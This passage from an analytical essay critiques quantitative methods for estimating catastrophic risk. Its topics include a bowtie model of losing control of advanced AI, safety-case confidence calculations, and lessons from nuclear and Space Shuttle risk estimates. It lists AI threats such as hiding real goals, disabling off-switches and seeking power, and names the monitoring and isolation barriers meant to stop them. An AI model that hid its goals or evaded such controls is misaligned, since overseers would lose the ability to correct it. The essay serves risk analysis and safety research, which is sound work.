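A more serious limitation is that the method does not add scenarios together. Its summary reports the highest risk level for each group of abilities, so that mild scenarios do not dilute severe ones. But with 50 independent scenarios like the one above, the probability that at least one occurs would be about 1.5%, two bands higher than for any one of them. The detailed results list the number of scenarios in each band, so a careful reader could notice this. Wisakanto and colleagues report favourable comments from expert reviewers, but they had only begun testing their tool with users and do not compare its estimates with real outcomes.

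### A bowtie model of losing control

A preprint from June 2026 goes further and gives a single probability that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It uses a *bowtie*, a diagram that joins a fault tree on the left to an event tree on the right, with the unwanted event in the middle. On the left are six threats, each with two or three barriers against it. The model multiplies the probability of each threat by the probabilities that its barriers fail, and then adds the six results. These are its central values:

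| Threat | Probability of the threat | All its barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| AI hides its real goals | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| AI disables its off-switches | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| People use AI maliciously | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |
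| Total | | | 12.4% |

For example, the barriers against an AI that hides its goals are training it to accept correction, monitoring it, and using techniques for aligning very capable systems. The model assumes that these fail 60%, 50% and 45% of the time, which gives a 13.5% chance that all three fail (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45). To allow for uncertainty, the model repeats the calculation 1,000 times, drawing every input at random from a range. The median result is 12.8%, and 90% of the results lie between 11.3% and 14.4%.

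This interval is much too narrow. Because the model draws the 23 inputs independently, high values for some usually offset low values for others. But someone who is too optimistic about one safeguard is probably too optimistic about the rest. The total is 4.3% with every input at the low end of its range and 30% with every input at the high end. Even the preprint's sensitivity test, which changes only the probabilities of the threats, gives results from 8.2% to 17.9%.

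The model also treats the barriers as independent, which could underestimate the risk, according to the preprint. If failures of the barriers against each threat overlapped as much as possible, so that all the barriers failed whenever the most reliable one did, the same central values would give a total of about 38%.

Many of the inputs have little evidence behind them. The 60% failure rate for isolating an AI system comes partly from informal games in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another to release it. For many other inputs, the preprint states that no source gives the number and that the value is inferred. It also cites agreement with expert surveys as support for its result, although it used some of the same surveys to choose the inputs.

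Its conclusion about severity seems mistaken. It reports that if people lose control, the average severity would be 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, and infers that the remaining safeguards would prevent about three quarters of the harm. But by its own formula, the 1.85 already includes the 12.8% chance of losing control. Dividing by that chance gives about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum because the formula adds the scores of six possible consequences. The model therefore provides no evidence that losing control would usually be mild.

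The 12.8% figure deserves little weight, but the diagram is still useful because it sets out the assumptions and lets a critic change them one at a time.

### How much dependence to model

Replacing the assumption of independence takes a lot of work because any two parameters might be correlated, and a model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop paper that five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. The left side of the bowtie has 23 inputs, which make 253 pairs.

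Most current models of AI risk assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection, so several stages of an attack become easier at once. But experts who struggle to estimate one probability may struggle even more to estimate how two are related. Adding those estimates could make a model's results less certain, which is a good reason to keep the number of parameters small.

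Another option is to model a shared cause directly. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI which hides its goals is capable enough to defeat most safeguards, in which case each of the three barriers fails 90% of the time. If the average failure rates stay at 60%, 50% and 45%, the barriers must fail about 47%, 33% and 26% of the time against a less capable AI. The chance that all three fail is then:

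0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.47 × 0.33 × 0.26 ≈ 25%

This is almost twice the 13.5% for independent barriers, and calculating it required only two new numbers. An analyst could also apply the same shared cause to the barriers against other threats, without estimating a correlation for every pair.

Researchers have not agreed which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. Besides fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks, Jackson and colleagues mention influence diagrams, which can also represent decisions. If two groups model the same danger with different structures, their results may be hard to compare. Workshop participants also doubted that more detail would help where data are poor, since a detailed model can look accurate while depending heavily on poorly supported assumptions.

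Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several imperfect models of the same danger, as well as using different models for different decisions. Two models might disagree widely about the expected damage but rank three defences in the same order, which could be enough to choose a defence. However, such agreement is weak evidence if the models share an assumption. For example, if both treat barriers as independent, their risk estimates could agree closely and both be far too low.

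### Confidence in a safety case

A risk model produces an estimate, and a safety case is the argument that this estimate is credible and low enough for the system's intended use. Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases should draw on risk models but cannot replace them, because a safety case is not meant to cover every scenario or to estimate how likely and severe each one is.

The argument in a safety case can also be wrong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how much confidence one deserves. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases that Bloomfield and Rushby describe. Their example comes from a safety case about cyberattacks. It claims that if AI made a new type of attack possible, the developer would detect this and take the AI system offline within seven days. The claim depends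 on seven components, to which they gave probabilities purely for illustration:

| Component | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects new attacks within one day | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The evidence about monitoring is sound | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Staff update the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The evidence about updating is sound | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Staff take the system offline within one more day | 0.8 | 0.2 |
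| The evidence about taking it offline is sound | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| These three steps together are enough | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The *product method* assumes the components are independent and multiplies the confidences, which gives 0.17. The *sum-of-doubts method* subtracts the sum of the doubts from 1. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the result is −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero.

The sum of doubts does not need to assume independence, although Barrett and colleagues say that both methods do. The chance that at least one component is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the components are related. The overall confidence also cannot exceed the confidence in the weakest component, which is 60%. An assessor who does not know how the doubts are related can therefore say only that the overall confidence is between 0 and 60%.

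All seven components have to be right, and that is more likely if their doubts overlap. Shared causes have the opposite effect on a pair of barriers, which protect people as long as one of them works and so are less useful if they fail together. Barrett and colleagues note that the same staff and budget may support the monitoring, the updating and the shutdown. If the main doubt about each is whether the company will pay for enough staff, the product method counts that doubt three times.

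To reach 95% overall confidence with seven equally reliable components, each needs a confidence p such that:

- by the product method, p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927
- by the sum of doubts, 1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 0.9929

Each component therefore needs about 99.3%, which Barrett and colleagues expect to be extremely difficult. A complete safety case is much larger than this fragment, and if it had 70 components, each would need about 99.93%.

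Some safety cases can avoid this problem by supporting a claim with two separate arguments, either of which would be enough. If each leaves a 10% doubt and the doubts are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If a tenth of each argument's doubt comes from an assumption they share, that chance rises to 1.8%.

### False precision and the search for flaws

One objection is that these calculations make guesses look precise. Nobody has the data to decide whether confidence in the monitoring should be 60% or 80%, and multiplying seven guesses does not make them more reliable. The calculated confidence also usually falls when an assessor splits a vague claim into two explicit ones, even though this makes the argument easier to check. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result to correct for this, but Barrett and colleagues describe such adjustments as ad hoc and subjective. Bloomfield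 and Rushby themselves recommend the calculations mainly for less critical systems.

Assurance 2.0 requires assessors to search for *defeaters*, reasons why the argument might fail. Until they have resolved a defeater or explicitly accepted the remaining risk, they must treat the claim as unsupported, however high its calculated probability. Barrett and colleagues provide a checklist for the search. For example, the designers of a test meant to show that an AI system lacks an ability may have assumed that conclusion from the start. A word such as "uplift", meaning the help that AI gives an attacker, may have a stricter meaning in one part of the argument than in another. Barrett and colleagues also want outsiders to be explicitly asked to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

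The probabilities can then help assessors decide which defeater to investigate first. In the example, disproving a defeater about the monitoring would raise confidence in that component from 60% to 85%, and overall confidence from 17% to 25%. Disproving one about taking the system offline would raise confidence in that component from 80% to 90%, but overall confidence only to 20%. If both investigations cost the same, assessors should investigate the monitoring defeater first. This conclusion would still hold if the probabilities were moderately wrong, whereas a decision to release a system because its safety case scored 95% might not.

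The reply is convincing for flaws that somebody can think of, but weaker for new kinds of attack, which are the reason for the monitoring. If assessors doubt that the monitoring would detect such an attack in time, Assurance 2.0 requires them to assess the resulting risk, even though nobody can describe the attack in advance. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that the argument depends less on foreseeing each attack.

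### What the rules require

Developers of the most advanced AI models now face formal demands for such assessments. The EU's code of practice helps companies comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI, though according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may demonstrate compliance in other ways. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later.

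Companies that sign the code's safety chapter commit to a framework for keeping *systemic risks*, the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models, at an acceptable level. Jackson and colleagues report that the code calls for modelling and estimating these risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define what those are. They also find no consensus on which methods qualify. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accepts less advanced methods only if they can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

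California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is more specific about the harm. It covers events that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Jackson and colleagues summarise it as requiring developers of the most advanced models to set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to publish their assessments and safety measures. But it too leaves most of the method to the developer.

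These gaps could change the answer substantially. Using the bowtie's central values, a developer who assumed independent barriers would report a 12% chance of losing control, while one who assumed the greatest possible overlap would report 38%. Touzet and colleagues propose that regulators require developers to account for such dependence, have independent experts audit the models, and compare the results with limits set in advance. Auditors would need a way to judge whether the developer's assumptions about dependence were reasonable.

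## How past estimates fared and how to state doubt about new ones

Engineers have used fault trees and event trees in nuclear power and spaceflight long enough to compare some of their estimates with real accidents. The comparison is rough because there have been few accidents, but it shows the kinds of mistakes analysts make.

### Core damage in nuclear reactors

The Reactor Safety Study (1975) estimated that an American reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compared this estimate with the worldwide record. Three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had occurred in about 15,000 reactor-years, or about one in 5,000, which is four times the estimated rate. The first two occurred within the first 4,000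 reactor-years, at ten times the estimated rate.

If the estimate had been right for every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more accidents would have been 4%. But the study covered only American plants, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. American reactors have had one such accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*). At the study's rate, the chance of at least one accident in that time was 17%, so the American record does not show that the estimate was wrong.

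The accident rate also depends on what analysts count. These versions all use figures that Siu and colleagues collected for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission:

| Reactors and accidents counted | Accidents | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors worldwide, including early and doubtful cases | 11 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Power reactors worldwide, without the doubtful cases | 6 | 1 in 2,600 |
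| Power reactors worldwide, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1 in 630 |
| American light-water reactors | 1 | 1 in 3,840 |

The highest rate counts Fukushima's three damaged reactors as three independent accidents, although the same tsunami struck them all.

Siu and colleagues object to using any of these rates for a particular plant, because the rates are calculated as if all reactors were identical and unchanging. In plant owners' models of 61 American units, the frequency of core damage ranges from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per year, with a median of 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 20,000. The average estimate from the American accident record is higher, at 3 × 10⁻⁴, but its 90% range of 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁴ includes the models' median.

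*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that statistical studies have almost universally found that plant models greatly underestimate the risk. These studies agree partly because they analyse many of the same few accidents. It is also hard to tell whether reactors have become safer. Rose and Sweeting, who estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, found little or no sign that operators had learned from past accidents. However, Siu and colleagues attribute part of the fall in the models' risk estimates to real improvements at the plants.

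The causes of the accidents are more informative than their number, because they suggest that the larger problem with early estimates was the risks they left out. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a factor the 1975 analysts had left out of the relevant probability. At Chernobyl, operators took kinds of actions that risk analyses did not then cover. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known risk, and one accident from known risks in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the 1975 estimate. Early analysts had also overestimated how often the events that start an accident would occur.

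Manufacturers of newer reactors make much stronger claims. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the campaign group WISE International, reports that Areva estimated one core-damage accident in 1.6 million reactor-years for its EPR design. By the rule of three, confirming this would take 4.8 million accident-free reactor-years, about 320 times the world's total operating experience.

### Learning from accidents that did not happen

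In 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to analyse *precursors*, events that could have been steps towards core damage. Analysts take a plant's event tree, mark the broken equipment as failed, and calculate the probability that the other failures needed for core damage would also have happened. For example, if a cooling pump turns out to have been broken for six months, they set its chance of working to zero and calculate how much this raised the risk.

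Adding these probabilities and dividing the sum by the years of operation gives an estimated accident rate. Suppose a group of reactors runs for 400 reactor-years and has 30 precursors that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, and one that had a 1 in 20 chance. The probabilities add up to 0.08, so the estimate is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, even though none has occurred.

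Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, searched about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. They estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times the core-melt rate in the Reactor Safety Study. Three Mile Island, where severe core damage did occur, accounted for about half of the estimate. William Cottrell, who directed the centre that did the work, warned that the estimate could be two or three times too low or as much as 100 times too high.

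The precursors also made it possible to check individual parts of the 1975 study. Many observed frequencies of starting events and safety-system failures were within a factor of ten of the study's values. This is reassuring about each part, but if an accident requires three failures and each estimated probability is ten times too low, their product is 1,000 times too low.

Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, gives a central estimate of 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year for 1969 to 1979 and 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for 1980 and 1981. Sattison attributes the fall to better equipment and added protection, but advises against reading a long-term trend from the programme's reports because the methods kept changing. Precursors show how often the first steps of an accident occur, but the probability of the remaining steps still comes from a model, which may omit the way the next accident will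 unfold.

### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 break-up of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, *Challenger* on the 25th and *Columbia* on the 113th.

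The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers had been right. Two accidents are therefore enough to reject the managers' figure but not to confirm the engineers', because the record is compatible with any constant risk between about 1 in 560 and 1 in 19.

The Shuttle's risk changed over time. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) estimated the risk of earlier flights using NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of experience. It put the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. It fell by about 40% after the redesign that followed *Challenger*. It later rose by about 80% when NASA changed how it applied foam to the external tank to comply with an order to stop using Freon, and more foam began to strike the Shuttle.

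The figure of 1 in 12 is also a model's output, and the flights provide little evidence for or against it. The first loss is only 1.3 times as likely to come on exactly the 25th flight if the risk per flight is 1 in 12 as it is if the risk is 1 in 100.

Benjamin and colleagues used the model to estimate how much risk analysts would have missed. They removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents and recalculated the risk. Just before *Challenger*'s last flight, a detailed analysis would have put the risk at about a fifth of its true value. The gap was larger for the early flights of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, where the total risk was about ten times the known risk. There was almost no gap for the American Delta rocket, which replaced the unreliable parts of an older design.

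They recommend adding a margin for unknown risks. The margin is about four times the calculated risk if the system uses new technology and its developers are under time pressure and care at least as much about cost or schedule as about safety. A calculated risk of 1 in 10,000 would become 1 in 2,000. Many AI projects would fit that description, but most of the evidence comes from rockets, which failed often enough for engineers to discover what they had missed. Overlooking a failure with a probability of one in a million hardly affects an estimate of 1 in 1,000. A fivefold correction is probably far too small for an estimate of one in a billion, because the same oversight would make that estimate about 1,000 times too low.

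### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this problem into a formula. A calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, which is what a risk report provides. P(X | not A) is the probability if the argument is flawed.

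Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at 10⁻⁹, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total probability is then 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁶. This is 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. A refined calculation that lowered the report's figure to 10⁻¹² would therefore barely change the total.

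A risk estimate can be wrong because of a flaw in the background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how common such errors are. One statistical study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, about 1% to 2% of drug doses were wrong. A safety assessment for a particle collider needed about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. That assessment put the risk of a planet-destroying reaction below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed that the argument used the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for the fact that nobody could have observed its destruction.

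Published uncertainty ranges usually leave out the possibility that the model is wrong or that scenarios are missing. Siu and colleagues found that the upper end of the range in older reactor studies was typically about ten or more times the lower end, but these ranges mostly covered uncertain inputs. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example, in which a physicist who had helped assess the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure holds only if the physics is right, and nobody can be that sure of the physics.

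### Choosing a value for the flawed case

P(X | not A) is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and Ord and colleagues concede that for the collider "we really have very little idea". Setting it to 1 gives a safe upper limit, but in the example that limit is 1 in 1,000, too high to be useful for most decisions.

A better starting point is the probability that the remaining evidence would support without the argument. For a learned component, that evidence could be its test record. With a uniform prior, 1,000 failure-free demands give a probability of about 1 in 1,000 that the next demand fails, which is the value in the example. A million failure-free demands would reduce it to about one in a million, and the total would fall from 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. This works only if the flaw in the argument does not also affect the test, as it would if both assumed the wrong operational profile.

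An assessor can also consider each kind of flaw separately. Suppose an analysis puts the probability of failure at 10⁻⁹, but there is a 1% chance that an arithmetic mistake hides a risk ten times higher and a 0.1% chance that the analysts missed a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁴. The possible arithmetic mistake adds about 10⁻¹⁰ to the estimate, and the possible missed failure adds about 10⁻⁷. Looking for missed failures is therefore much more valuable here than checking the arithmetic.

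Separating the flaws also ensures that both probabilities use the same definition of "flawed". Flaws of every kind, including misprints, are common but rarely dangerous, while errors that would change the conclusion are rarer but more serious. An assessor who combines the frequency of the first group with the danger of the second will overestimate the risk. Correcting a flaw can even lower the estimated limit, as in the collider case, where the researchers' corrected limit was 10⁻¹² per year.

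One objection to the formula is that doubt about an argument could lower the probability as well as raise it. That is true in general, but when the calculated probability is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. Another objection is that the argument for the formula may itself be flawed. But even with a 90% chance that the original report should be taken at face value, the estimate would be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, which is still 100 times the report's figure.

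As in a safety case, adding a second, independent argument helps much more than refining the first. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster when both are flawed is still 1 in 1,000, the possibility that both are flawed adds only 10⁻⁹ to the estimated probability of disaster.

### Belief, plausibility and ranges

Ord and colleagues still combine everything into one probability. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that this hides how much of the answer comes from ignorance. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank.

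At least one of the six faces has a star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls the *belief* in a star. Two faces are blank, so up to four could have stars, and the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 comes from the three unseen faces. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, assuming the unseen faces resemble the seen ones. A Bayesian who began with a uniform prior for the share of stars would say 37%.

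The mathematics behind this is the theory of *belief functions*, also called Dempster–Shafer theory. Ordinary probability divides a total weight of 1 among the individual outcomes. A belief function can also give weight to a set of outcomes without dividing it among them. Here, "star" gets 1/6, "blank" gets 2/6 and "star or blank" gets 3/6. The belief in an outcome is the weight that can only belong to it, and its plausibility is all the weight that could belong to it.

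For the die, belief and plausibility are also the lowest and highest possible probabilities of a star. Lohn warns that this interpretation can fail when an analyst combines conflicting evidence. Suppose one expert is 15% certain that AI will cause a catastrophe and 85% certain that it will not, while for another expert the figures are 20% and 80%. Multiplying their weights gives 0.03 for agreement on a catastrophe, 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe and 0.29 for contradiction. *Dempster's rule* discards the contradiction and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%, for a catastrophe. *Yager's rule* counts the contradiction as ignorance, so the belief is 3% and the plausibility is 32%.

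Dempster's result is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats the two figures as independent evidence against a catastrophe. Bayes' theorem gives the same 4.2% if both experts started from a probability of 50%. But if both had started from 1%, their estimates of 15% and 20% would reflect strong evidence for a catastrophe, and combining that evidence would give 81%. Dempster's rule therefore does not avoid the choice of a prior in this case. Lohn acknowledges that the available rules can give very different and sometimes paradoxical results.

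The method is more convincing as a way to find out what experts disagree about. Two experts might both give a 25% probability of catastrophe, one with strong evidence on both sides (a belief and a plausibility of 25%) and the other with almost no evidence (a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%). Lohn suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. Nobody knows how accurately people can answer these questions, and most experts are poorly calibrated even when they give ordinary probability ranges.

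Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) also works with a range. In the earlier example, an assessor was 90% confident that a fleet of cars met a strict goal. The confidence that the cars match human drivers could then be anywhere from 90% to 100%, and the fatality-free test miles raise the lower end to 95%. Unlike Dempster's rule, CBI applies Bayes' theorem to every prior the assessor allows, so the worst case remains a true bound on the probability if the stated beliefs are right. The assessor has to rule out some priors, because allowing every possible prior gives a range of 0% to 100% both before and after the test.

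### Why decisions still need probabilities

Suppose somebody offers you a ticket for $1.50 that pays $6 if the die shows a star. The average payout is $1 at the lowest possible probability and $4 at the highest, so you cannot tell from the range whether to buy. You still have to decide, and if you refuse because of the odds, you are acting as if the probability were below 1/4. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about AI and the *Challenger* launch. Doing nothing is also a choice, so decision-makers have to use rough and contested probabilities when they have nothing better.

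*Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) defends this approach more generally. Bayesian probability can represent both randomness and lack of knowledge, so it does not require a long record of past events. A decision-maker who especially fears large losses should give them more weight when comparing outcomes, rather than raise their probabilities. Mixing that fear into the probabilities makes it impossible to tell whether people disagree about the facts or about what they are willing to risk.

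Paté-Cornell mainly criticizes qualitative ratings such as "low" or "serious". They do not allow a consistent comparison of risks, and they generally ignore dependence between failures, such as a common cause that disables two barriers at once. This criticism applies to anyone who would return to such ratings because AI risk estimates are weak, though not to Lohn, whose method also uses numbers.

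Using the worst end of a range does not always lead to the safest decision. If a regulator keeps driverless cars off the road until they pass a worst-case test, people will keep driving and causing fatal crashes, and more people may die than if the cars had been allowed.

The decision analysts seem right that a choice requires a probability, or a rule that amounts to one, but Lohn is right that the probability alone leaves out whether more evidence could change the choice. If you knew that a die had a 37% chance of showing a star, you would pay nothing to inspect it further. If the 37% were an estimate made with three faces unseen, looking at two of them could change your mind about the ticket, because two blanks would lower the estimate to about 21%, below the 25% needed to make the ticket worth buying. A Bayesian can express this difference with a distribution over the number of stars,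 though Lohn objects that the evidence often does not justify the shape of such distributions.

American nuclear regulators deal with uncertainty in risk estimates partly by comparing options. When a plant owner proposes a change, the regulators look at the difference between the estimated core-damage frequencies before and after it. Many errors in the model affect both estimates, so the difference is less sensitive to them. The regulators treat an increase of up to about 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year as small, but they do not base their decision on that number alone.

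### Checks that do not require a disaster

An assessor can test part of a risk model by using it to forecast events that are common enough to count. Suppose a model of a driverless fleet predicts 20 near misses in the next three months, and 45 occur. If the prediction had been right, the chance of at least 45 would have been about one in a million, so the model is wrong about how often near misses, the first step towards a crash, occur. The same result would be about 70,000 times as likely under a rival model that predicted 40. Common scoring rules can easily separate forecasts like these but barely distinguish between very small probabilities.

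*Backtesting* means freezing a model and its data at the start of a past period, then comparing the model's predictions with what happened during that period. Hamlin's reconstruction of the Shuttle's risk was not a backtest, because the model already included the lessons of both accidents. Jackson and colleagues see two obstacles to backtesting models of AI risk. The catastrophes that the models describe have not happened, and sources differ widely on how much damage smaller incidents, such as cyberattacks, have caused.

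They suggest testing single assumptions instead, for example with randomised trials. Suppose a model of cyberattacks assumes that AI raises a novice's chance of completing one stage from 10% to 20%. In a trial with 200 novices in each group, the measured difference would have a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a serious mistake in the assumption, but the trial would not show how many novices would attempt a real attack.

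Analysts can also vary each input to see how much it affects the result. If a large change in an input hardly affects the result, that input's accuracy matters less. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for every assumption, so that the people who maintain the model know what to revise when a more capable AI system appears or attackers change their methods.

Finally, two teams can estimate the same risk without seeing each other's work. If their answers differ by a factor of 100, at least one team must be wrong by a factor of ten or more. In the reactor studies of the 1980s, the regulator's results differed, apparently systematically, from industry's, and Siu and colleagues say that explaining this would require a detailed review of each study. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because separate teams can make the same mistake, as the programmers in Knight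 and Leveson's experiment did. Ord and colleagues therefore propose that one team try to assess the risk objectively while the other tries to show that the danger is real, with each repeatedly criticising the other's work. Where the two still disagree, they can swap assumptions one at a time until they find the ones responsible for the gap.
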